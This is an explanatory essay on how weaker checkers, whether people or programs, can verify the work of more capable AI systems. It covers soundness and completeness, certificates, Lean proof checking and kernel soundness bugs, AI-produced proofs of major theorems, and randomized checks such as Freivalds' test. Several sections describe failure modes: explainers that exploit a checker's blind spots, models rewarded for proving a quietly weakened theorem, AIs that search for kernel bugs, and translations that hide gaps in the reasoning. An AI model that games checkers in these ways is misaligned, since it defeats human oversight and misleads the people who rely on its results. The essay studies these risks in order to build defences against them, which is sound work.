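# Which AI explanations a weaker checker can still check

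## What does it take for a weaker checker to check an explanation?

AI systems now produce advice, proofs and analyses that the people receiving them could not have produced themselves. Those people still have to decide whether to act on them. Scalable oversight is the general problem of how a person, or a weaker program, can supervise a more capable system. An obvious first step is to ask the system to explain itself. The recipient can test some explanations piece by piece, with ordinary skill and a little time, but can do little with others except read them and decide whether they are convincing.

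The *explainer* is the more capable party, usually an AI, that makes a claim and supports it. The *checker* is the less capable person or program that decides whether to accept the claim. Suppose an AI analyzes a hospital's data and advises the hospital to lower the standard dose of a drug from 300 to 240 milligrams. The AI is the explainer, and the hospital's pharmacists, who cannot repeat the analysis, are the checker.

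### Soundness and completeness

The pharmacists can mistakenly accept bad advice or reject good advice. The theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science that studies how a weak party can question a powerful one, has a standard term for protection against each mistake. A checking procedure has *soundness* if it rejects a false claim with high probability whatever the explainer does. It has *completeness* if it accepts a true claim with high probability when the explainer supports it honestly. A useful procedure needs both, since a pharmacist could achieve perfect soundness by rejecting every recommendation or perfect completeness by accepting every one.

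*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies both ideas to a person questioning a language model. It fixes two error levels in advance, δ and γ. The probability of accepting a false claim must be at most δ, even if the model tailors each answer to the questions so far, and the probability of accepting a true claim from an honest model must be at least 1 − γ. Unlike classical theory, the paper allows for a checker who makes mistakes, which matter more as the number of checks grows. If a pharmacist carries out each check correctly 99% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of completing a hundred checks without a mistake is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the claim is rejected at the first failed check, a true claim could then be rejected more often than it is accepted. Using fewer checks would reduce this risk but let more false claims through.

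The words "whatever the explainer does" matter most in the definition of soundness. Suppose a pharmacist catches 95% of the errors in ordinary prescriptions, and nearly all the ones she misses are mix-ups between milligrams and micrograms. Her checking works fairly well against honest mistakes, but it is close to useless against an explainer that has noticed the pattern and is trying to get a false claim accepted, because every error will then be a mix-up of units. Zhang and colleagues point to the same weakness in language models that act as judges. Their verdicts agree well with human preferences overall, but they favour answers for their position or length, or because the judge itself wrote them. An explainer can exploit such weaknesses without intending to deceive. If developers train a model on how often it wins approval, training will favour whatever wins approval, including errors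 the checker tends to miss.

### Finding an answer and confirming it

A weaker party can check a stronger one because confirming an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone testing whether 8,051 is prime by trying the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) reaches the first one that divides it, 83, on the twenty-third attempt. Someone who already has the equation 8,051 = 83 × 97 needs only one multiplication to confirm that 8,051 isn't prime. The difference grows quickly as the numbers get larger. Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that if the two factors are primes of 1,000 digits each, recovering them from their product is practically impossible, while confirming them takes a split second. Encryption on the internet relies on this difference.

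The pair of factors is a *certificate*, a piece of data that lets a simple procedure confirm an answer without finding it again. Lying doesn't help the explainer here, because no wrong pair of numbers multiplies to 8,051. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) uses another standard example, satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether a collection of yes-or-no variables can be set so that a long logical formula comes out true. If it can, the explainer shows the setting and the checker works through the formula. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have certificates like these.

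If the explainer instead claims that *no* setting makes the formula true, it can't prove this by showing the checker a single setting. A formula with a hundred variables has about 10^30 settings, and computer scientists know of no kind of certificate for this claim that stays short in every case.

"This plan has no hidden flaw" is the same kind of claim. A flaw is often easy to confirm once somebody points it out. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, says in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that people are bad at finding bugs in a large code base but find it much easier to judge whether a bug flagged by a second model is real. Nobody can point to one place in a plan that confirms it has no flaws. In the hospital, a checker can confirm from one patient's record that somebody did badly on the lower dose, but would need more than any single record to confirm that nobody will.

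A weaker checker can sometimes confirm that something does not exist without searching every case. For example, "8,053 is prime" means that no whole number between 1 and 8,053 divides it evenly, and a checker working by division would need 24 failed attempts to confirm this. But mathematicians have proved theorems about primes that give short certificates of primality, even for enormous numbers. Machine-checked proofs matter so much here because a finite proof can rule out infinitely many cases. However, somebody has to state the claim precisely enough to prove it, and claims like "there is no hidden flaw" are seldom that precise.

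### How general is the gap?

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, writes that the gap between the effort of solving a problem and the effort of checking a solution exists everywhere but varies greatly in size. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Some things take more work to check than to propose, such as the facts in an essay, or a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a sentence to recommend and years to test. Wei also observes that preparation can widen the gap. With an answer key, anybody can mark a competition problem, and with good test cases, a programmer can judge code without reading it.

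Wei is mainly interested in training. His "verifier's law" holds that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify, because developers can reward a model for whatever they can measure. One of his conditions is that the check correlates as tightly as possible with the solution's quality, which is a weaker requirement than soundness. Wei remarks that any layperson can quickly see whether a website like Instagram works, but a layperson could see that the buttons work without being able to see whether the site leaks passwords. Similarly, a program written to pass a fixed set of tests may not do anything else properly.

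John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. He says people who expect it to be easier take their intuition from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample is the question of whether a computer program ever stops running. Writing a program that stops is trivial, but no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it stops.

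A commenter on the post replied that a checker need not handle every program. If the explainer offers an obscure one, the checker can send it back and ask for a program that clearly stops. This is a good reply. It gives up some completeness to protect soundness, so the checker will reject true claims that lack adequate support. The response was that an adversary will look for a program that seems clear but isn't. The two sides also disagreed about how much checking has to achieve. The sceptic said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The defender answered that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching the problem.

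Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who takes the optimistic side, argues from experience in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that verification in research and development is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". Wentworth disagrees in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he researched his keyboard or refrigerator in depth, he would usually find faults that make his life worse and that he had never thought to look for. Even if an AI gave him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was the best for him, he adds, he could not check it, because he does not understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof assumes the right ones.

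Part of this dispute comes from confusing the claim that checking is easier than finding with the claim that checking is easy. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), an economic model of highly capable AI, addresses the second claim. It defines "human measurability" as the share of tasks for which the cost of checking the outcome, c_H, is below a budget B, the most that anyone will pay for the check. The cost of finding the answer is not in the formula. If an analysis takes 10,000 hours to produce and 1,000 to check, checking is ten times faster, but a hospital with 100 hours to spare still cannot do it. Christiano may well be right about the ratio in most technical work. But when the explainer is much more capable than the checker, the budget is the tighter constraint. People in ordinary research and development also have little experience with colleagues who are far cleverer than their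 reviewers and want a false result accepted.

Experiments with language models partly support both sides. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong, and 29 models then tried to reproduce the marks. When the three original models marked their own work, they marked a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly on nearly all problems. But a model that marked every step "right" would score exactly the share it had written correctly, so the result shows only that the steps the models flagged as wrong were more often wrong than right.

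The weaker models in the test came close to accepting every step. The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones, so its completeness was nearly perfect and its soundness very low. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) held the checker fixed and varied the explainer. The checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason coherently from it. Checkers also rejected correct solutions, which reduced completeness. They often worked out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer was more often wrong.

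All these models are old, and the exact percentages will not carry over to current ones. The important finding is that a more capable explainer's errors were harder for the same checker to catch. Nobody in either study had asked the explainers to get anything past the checker.

### A true claim and a faithful explanation

So far the question has been whether the claim is true. People often also want an explanation to describe how the model reached its answer. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports what actually produced that answer.

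An explanation's faithfulness does not determine whether its answer is correct. Someone might factor 8,051 by noticing that it is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), but claim to have found the factors by patient division. That explanation is unfaithful, but the factors are right, and a checker can confirm them by multiplying. Zhang and colleagues call this "verifiability without transparency", meaning that the checker gets grounds for accepting a claim without seeing the model's internal workings. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong answer. The hospital's AI might accurately report that it averaged the blood levels in 200 records, but if those records came from the wrong ward, the recommended dose may be wrong.

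What the pharmacists need to check depends on how they will use the AI. To decide on this dose, they need to know whether 240 milligrams is right. If they plan to rely on the AI for the next thirty drugs without checking each one, they also need to know what it bases its advice on, and they can't learn that by confirming one dose.

### Four kinds of explanation

In factoring, the explainer adds only search. Lechner and colleagues think an AI's advantage over people will probably lie less in computation than in facts about the world that it has learned and people have not. The dose recommendation depends on such facts, so the pharmacists can't confirm it by multiplication alone. The AI could support the recommendation in four ways, each of which would give the pharmacists something different to do.

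The AI could offer a derivation from stated equations. At a steady dose, and if the body absorbs all of the drug, the average level in the blood equals the dose divided by the product of the clearance and the hours between doses. Clearance is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour. Suppose the target is 10 milligrams per litre, with a dose every 12 hours. At the textbook clearance of 2.5 litres per hour, a dose of 300 milligrams gives this level. The AI says that this hospital's patients clear only 2.0 litres per hour, so 300 milligrams would give 12.5 milligrams per litre, and the dose should be 240 milligrams to bring the level back to 10. The pharmacists can redo this arithmetic in a minute. They can also ask whether the equation suits the drug and where the figure of 2.0 came from.

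The AI could instead make many small claims that the pharmacists can look up, by citing 200 patient records with the dose and blood level in each. The pharmacists can compare the records with what the AI reported. If 200 is too many, they can check twenty at random. They can also ask how the AI chose these 200 patients from all those who took the drug.

A third option is for the AI to predict the blood levels of the next 50 patients. The hospital locks the predictions away, treats the patients, then measures their levels and compares the two. Nobody needs to understand how the AI made its predictions, but the hospital has to wait for the results, and some patients may receive a wrong dose in the meantime.

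Or the AI could give a *narrative rationale*, an account in ordinary language of why the claim is true. It might write that many of the hospital's patients are elderly and that the liver enzymes that break down this drug are less active in them, so the drug builds up. The pharmacists can read this, ask follow-up questions, and ask a pharmacologist whether it sounds right. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments on how well people judge such accounts. To do more than judge how it sounds, the pharmacists would have to test something the account implies, for instance by measuring enzyme activity in a group of patients and seeing whether it predicts their blood levels of the drug.

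A real recommendation would probably mix these. The derivation above assumes a clearance of 2.0 litres per hour, and the AI might support that number with the patient records or only with the story about enzymes. The arithmetic would be correct either way.

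## Can a proof be trusted when nobody can read it?

The two factors of 8,051 are a certificate that fits on one line. Computer scientists have found certificates for many other kinds of answer, some far too long for anyone to read. McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2011) argue in *Certifying Algorithms* that a program should supply a certificate with every answer, so that users can trust the answer without trusting the program.

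Suppose a hospital asks a program to split its nurses between a day shift and a night shift so that no two who have quarrelled work together. If the program finds a split, the split is the certificate, and the checker confirms that the two nurses in each quarrel are on different shifts. If the program answers that no split exists, it can supply a ring of quarrels with an odd number of people. Say Ana has quarrelled with Ben, Ben with Carla, Carla with Dan, Dan with Eve, and Eve with Ana. If Ana works days, then Ben must work nights, Carla days, Dan nights and Eve days, which puts Eve on the same shift as Ana. In mathematical terms, the quarrels form a graph, the split is a two-colouring, the ring is an odd cycle, and a graph with a two-colouring is bipartite. Every graph has either a two-colouring or an odd cycle, so a correct program can always supply one or the other.

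The checker has to understand why an odd cycle rules out a split, which takes a minute, but not how the program searched. A bug in the program may stop it from finding a certificate, but can't make a false certificate pass the check.

Showing that no setting of its variables makes a logical formula true may take a very long proof, but a program can still check it. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) produced a famous example in *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*. Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The problem is whether the whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a colouring proves it. It becomes impossible at 7,825, and proving that means ruling out 2^7825 colourings. Their software ruled them out with a proof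 of about 200 terabytes, made of very small logical steps, which a separate and much simpler program checked. No person will ever read that proof, so the reason to believe it is that each step is simple and a program checked them all.

### How a proof assistant works

That proof needed only yes-or-no variables, while most mathematics also involves infinite sets, functions and limits. A *proof assistant* is software for writing proofs about such things with no steps left out. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

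To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers a and b is even, the explainer must name a whole number whose double is a + b, because Lean's library defines an even number as twice some whole number. Given a = 2k and b = 2m, the explainer offers k + m and cites the library's distributive law for the equation 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). The *kernel*, a small program at the centre of the proof assistant, confirms that the law yields this equation and that the equation meets the definition of "even". It would have rejected k × m. Every statement in Lean is a type, roughly a specification of what would count as a proof of it, and the kernel checks that the object it receives has that type.

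People seldom write such steps by hand. They type commands, and other parts of Lean search for useful theorems, fill in details and pass the result to the kernel. Those parts can have many bugs without endangering soundness, because the kernel checks their output. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, insists on this division in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). An attacker can always bypass the outer software and send a proof straight to the kernel, so the kernel has to reject bad proofs unaided. An AI that writes proofs is also untrusted, and the kernel checks its proofs the same way whether it found them by insight or by trying a million things.

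A reader still has to trust the kernel and the statement. Lean's reference manual warns that the software can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one anyone intended. The manual also distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which try to mislead the user or exploit a bug, and it tells users to treat any unreviewed AI-generated proof as malicious. The definition of soundness makes the same assumption.

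Until recently, few people had to worry about proofs nobody could read, because formal proofs took so much work to produce. Hales writes that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

### Is it the right statement?

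In his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives a small example of a wrong statement. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Buzzard writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers", and the code compiles. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

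This slip is fairly harmless because any attempt to prove the statement will fail, although an explainer could still prove its opposite in a line or two and claim that Lean had refuted Fermat's Last Theorem. Slips that make a theorem easier are more dangerous. *FaithSieve* (2026), a system for evaluating mathematical proofs, lists ways an AI's translation into Lean can go wrong: the AI may add a condition, weaken the conclusion, reverse an implication, or swap in a different claim that it can prove. The kernel will accept a correct proof of the easier theorem. If developers reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, such slips earn it rewards whenever it can't prove the real theorem.

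On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers produced by its models. Buzzard counts about 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper has a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees a paper, a Lean file and a successful check could easily assume that the check covers the paper's main theorem. Buzzard has no reason to think that the rest of the code will fail, but says that nobody has tested it systematically.

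An expert can read the two lines about Fermat in seconds, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes over 10,000 lines of definitions on top of Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. In another project, the company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The meaning of that statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He writes that the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

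This is stronger evidence than it sounds, since a statement that listed a wrong group would probably be false and so impossible to prove. But it protects mainly against honest mistakes, because an explainer that controls the definitions can keep adjusting them until it gets a statement it can prove.

It is safer for someone other than the explainer to write the theorem statement first. Lean's Comparator tool takes two files, one from the checker that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank, and one from the explainer that contains the proof. Comparator checks that both files state the same theorem, so the explainer can't substitute a different one by changing what a familiar symbol means somewhere in millions of lines. It also checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Otherwise the explainer could add the theorem itself as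 an axiom instead of proving it.

The arrangement works when people can write down what they want to know. The hospital pharmacists could have Lean check the arithmetic behind the lower dose, but they would have to enter their patients' clearance of 2.0 litres per hour as an assumption. No library defines those patients in a way that would let anyone derive it.

### Is the kernel right?

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that you always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was wrong, but Lean's kernel accepted it.

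De Moura traces the error to a missing check. When the kernel processed a certain complicated kind of data type, it dropped some of the parameters before examining them, so it could accept a meaningless object placed there. Such an object could be used to prove `False`, the statement in Lean that has no valid proof. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, Kumar could equally have "proved" the Collatz conjecture, or that 1 = 2. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report.

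The disproof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the programmer Chris Bailey's independently written checker for Lean proofs. Nanoda examined the place that the kernel skipped, but that version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the kind of object hidden there. Nanoda's bug was fixed before anyone reported the kernel bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

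The logician Lawrence Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was skeptical of independent checkers after this, because he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported something close to a counterexample. A researcher at OpenAI, using an AI specialized in cybersecurity, had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and the independent checker nanoda caught all of them. Nobody had used those bugs to pass off a false theorem. But soundness is about what a determined explainer could do, so bugs found by deliberately attacking the kernel are the relevant test.

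Bugs like these mattered less when only people wrote proofs, because an honest mathematician would hardly ever stumble on one. The Collatz bug, for example, could not be triggered in normal use. An AI under pressure to produce a proof might search for such bugs, although Joachim Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen one do so without being asked.

Breitner, a Lean developer, wanted a checker with a proof of its own soundness. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote both under Breitner's supervision, and the checker, con-leche, was ready by October. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), the proof establishes that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche cannot accept one unless set theory is inconsistent.

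De Moura notes that the proof covers con-leche's algorithm, but the compiler that turns it into a running program could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would now have to exist in two unrelated compilers to do damage. The approach is also somewhat circular, because Lean's ordinary kernel checked the proof about con-leche. To exploit that, though, an attacker would have had to plant a flaw in con-leche, get a false proof of its soundness past the ordinary kernel, and later fool the other checkers.

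The Lean Kernel Arena, a public test suite, had 36 checkers by December. It ranks them first by how many invalid proofs they accept, then by how many valid ones they reject.

### Checking the Riemann hypothesis

Most of these tools already existed on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spread. It says that every zero except −2, −4, −6 and so on has real part ½. Alpöge also proved the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions.

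The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, called modules. A version in ordinary mathematical prose had run to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge thought it inappropriate to publish something so unreadable. In his short announcement, he acknowledged that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. Claude had outpaced him near the end. So on the day of the release, nobody, including Alpöge, could vouch for the proof in the traditional way, by having followed it.

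Eight days earlier, Buzzard had posted four questions to ask in such cases. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarizes them as whether the statement in Lean matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof depends on a flaw in the kernel. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all four answers were satisfactory.

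The statement was unusually easy to check because Mathlib already contained a two-line definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, shows that two files hold everything that Alpöge claimed and the other 175,185 modules support them. A person can find out what the kernel accepted without reading the supporting modules.

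Compiling mostly depended on having enough hardware. Anthropic had earlier asked Buzzard to look at its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but his machine ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes. This time dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.

For the third question, the community wrote a separate file that contains the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche each confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib was byte-for-byte identical to the official one and that the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

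The next step was to run the proof through several kernels. Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, exported the complete proof as a plain data file so that no malicious code in the original could interfere with the checkers. The file was 62 gigabytes, less than a three-thousandth of the size of the Pythagorean triples proof. Nanoda accepted it in 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 processor threads, and con-leche in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64. Lean's own kernel accepted every module, and so did lean4lean, another checker, after Sutherland raised its step limit for five modules. The slightly older copies of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. These problems were failures of completeness. No checker found an error, and updated copies of con-leche and con-ron soon accepted the proof.

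Claude wrote con-leche and also did much of the work on the proof, so it was in effect checking its own work. That would be a serious problem if con-leche had been the only checker, or if we had only Claude's word that it was sound. But nanoda and Lean's kernel, which people had written years earlier, accepted the same file. To get a false theorem through, Claude would have had to find a flaw in each of them that the same proof could exploit. The Collatz affair shows that this can happen with two checkers when one is out of date. It is much harder with several current ones, and mathematicians are right to treat the Riemann hypothesis as proved.

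Alpöge expected others to shorten the argument quickly, and they did. On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the shorter version's 794 modules compiled, that its theorems were identical to the originals, and that six kernels accepted them in a five-hour run. Sernau's group also laid out a 300,000-line edition for human readers.

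### The argument on paper

The Riemann proof came without a paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that when an AI supplies both a written argument and a Lean proof, checking the Lean proof does not necessarily check the written argument, though readers tend to assume it does.

Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that proof in Lean. The factoring is wrong because at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The claim is true and Lean correctly accepted the new proof, but the written proof was still wrong.

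Bastounis and colleagues then looked at a much bigger case, a proof OpenAI announced in September 2026 that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a paper together with Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of one function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. For a later estimate, about pressure, the code proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check supports the final theorem but leaves the paper's own lemmas to ordinary peer review. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. A mathematician who borrows the lemma for other work may be relying on something nobody has checked, though this doesn't matter to someone who only wants the theorem.

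Translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, provably harder than deciding whether a computer program ever stops. This result covers every possible text, including hopelessly ambiguous ones, and it doesn't prevent anyone from checking a particular paper whose authors are willing to clarify it. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026), a study of proofs from Euclid's *Elements*, offers a practical approach, which is to cut the written proof into pieces and formalize each one separately, so that a gap in the reasoning shows up where it occurs. If an AI formalizes the whole theorem at once, it can repair the gap without telling anyone.

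### Truth and understanding

Some critics think that all this checking misses the point of a proof. In 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticize it and use its ideas. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), DeMillo and Lipton apply this argument to OpenAI's release of 722 papers and accuse the company of polluting mathematics with manuscripts that nobody has time to read. They write that a Lean verdict carries a single bit of information, and that even if the statement and the software are perfect, a proof that teaches graduate students nothing has a usefulness of "effectively zero".

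The kernel checks a finished proof wherever it came from, so they are wrong on both counts when they claim that anyone who accepts a machine-checked proof must trust the AI's reasoning and the software that turned it into Lean code. Their worries about the kernel and the compiler are reasonable, and con-ron and the independent checkers exist to address them. They are also right that definitions can fail. Their example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which says that the number of corners, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces equals 2. The result is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside, and mathematicians took a century to settle which solids the formula covers.

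But Euler's contemporaries could read his argument, so the example also shows that a readable proof does not guarantee truth. A more recent example came on the day Alpöge released his code, when Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

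A subtler objection is that accepting a Lean certificate means taking somebody's word for it. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that proofs are special because a mathematician can in principle work through one without relying on anyone's testimony. This requires a proof that people can share and understand. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He wants mathematicians to keep playing the sceptic until they have convinced themselves.

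Friedman has a point, although this is an odd kind of authority. Sutherland's page has the data file and the commands, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory can repeat the con-leche check in under four minutes. That is more like repeating an experiment than believing an expert. In practice, most mathematicians have always taken long proofs outside their own field on trust, without being able to repeat a check like this. But repeating the check doesn't explain why the theorem is true.

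The philosopher Yehuda Rav imagined a machine, Pythiagora, that could instantly determine whether any conjecture was true. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) observes that if proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians could stop proving things and rely on the machine. But they would lose the methods and ideas that proofs contain. Avigad (2026) likewise argues in *Mathematical Understanding* that mathematics aims at understanding as well as true statements. These arguments don't cast doubt on the truth of a theorem that Lean has checked. The critics are saying that people also want understanding from proofs, which Lean's kernel was never designed to provide.

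How much it matters that nobody understands the proof depends on how the result will be used. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, which was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. The hypothesis is now a theorem, so a programmer can rely on the test without reading any of the proof. DeMillo and Lipton write that nobody goes through mathematics systematically removing such "ifs", but this programmer only needed to know whether the hypothesis was true. A number theorist who hopes to extend the proof to still larger families of functions needs its ideas, and a verdict from six kernels is of little help.

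People began to extract those ideas only after the check was finished or well under way. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas from the first days, divides the argument into three stages. The first uses number theory to prove an estimate about sums over primes, the second uses analysis and that estimate to exclude zeros to the right of the line, and the third uses a symmetry of the functions to exclude zeros to the left. Almost all the difficulty is in the estimate. Rubinstein, who checked the proof at the University of Waterloo, also began writing a guide in the style of classical number theory with the help of several AI models. Its second draft, two days after the release, ran to 265 pages and reduced the estimate to thirteen hypotheses. It proved none of them outright and still referred readers to the Lean code for them.

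## How can a checker verify a computation too large to repeat?

Every program that checked the Riemann proof went through all of its steps. Many computations are too long for that, so the checker has to decide after looking at a small part of the work. If it picks that part at random, it will probably miss a single false step from the explainer. Computer scientists have found random questions whose answers depend on the whole computation, so a false step anywhere is likely to be detected.

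### Multiplying by a random vector

A matrix is a table of numbers. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. Suppose an explainer supplies a matrix C and claims that it is the product of two such matrices, A and B. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to test this claim, which Rao's *Lecture 13* (2023) describes. The checker picks a column r of 1,000 random zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is right, the two results always agree. The test takes about three million multiplications.

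For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the explainer's claimed product, C, has 51 instead of 50. If the checker draws r = (0, 1), then Br = (6, 8) and A(Br) = (22, 50), but Cr = (22, 51), so the checker rejects C. If it draws r = (1, 0), A(Br) and Cr both equal (19, 43), so it misses the error.

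A wrong matrix has at most a 1/2 chance of passing each round. Suppose the entry in row 5 and column 8 of C is wrong. If the other numbers in r stay fixed, switching the eighth from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides in row 5, so they can agree there for at most one of the two choices. After 20 rounds with fresh vectors, the chance of missing the error is at most 1 in 2^20, less than one in a million, and the checker has done 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. *CSE525*, a set of University of Washington course notes, adds that the chance of missing an error in each round falls to 1/d if the checker works with remainders modulo a prime d and draws the numbers in r from 0 to d − 1. With d = 101, three rounds bring the chance below one in a million.

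Recomputing one randomly chosen entry of C would find a single wrong entry only one time in a million. Freivalds' test does much better because every entry of C affects the comparison. The test could also help a person with limited patience. Zhang and colleagues give an example with assumed figures for how taxing each step is. They calculate that someone could reach the error targets with five randomized checks of a matrix product, but not by spending the same effort on multiplying directly.

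The explainer has to hand over C before the checker draws r. If the explainer knew that r would be (1, 0), it could write anything in the second column undetected. Its greater ability doesn't help it predict r, because the checker picks r by fair coin tosses.

### The sum-check protocol

A checker can use several rounds of questions to test a sum with far too many terms to add up. The sum-check protocol does this with polynomials, and two variables are enough to show how. All the arithmetic below is modulo 101, so only the remainder after dividing by 101 counts, and 167 is the same as 66.

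Let g(x, y) = xy + 2x + y. The explainer claims to know the sum of g over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the true sum is 7. This sum is easy to compute directly, but suppose the checker can compute g only once.

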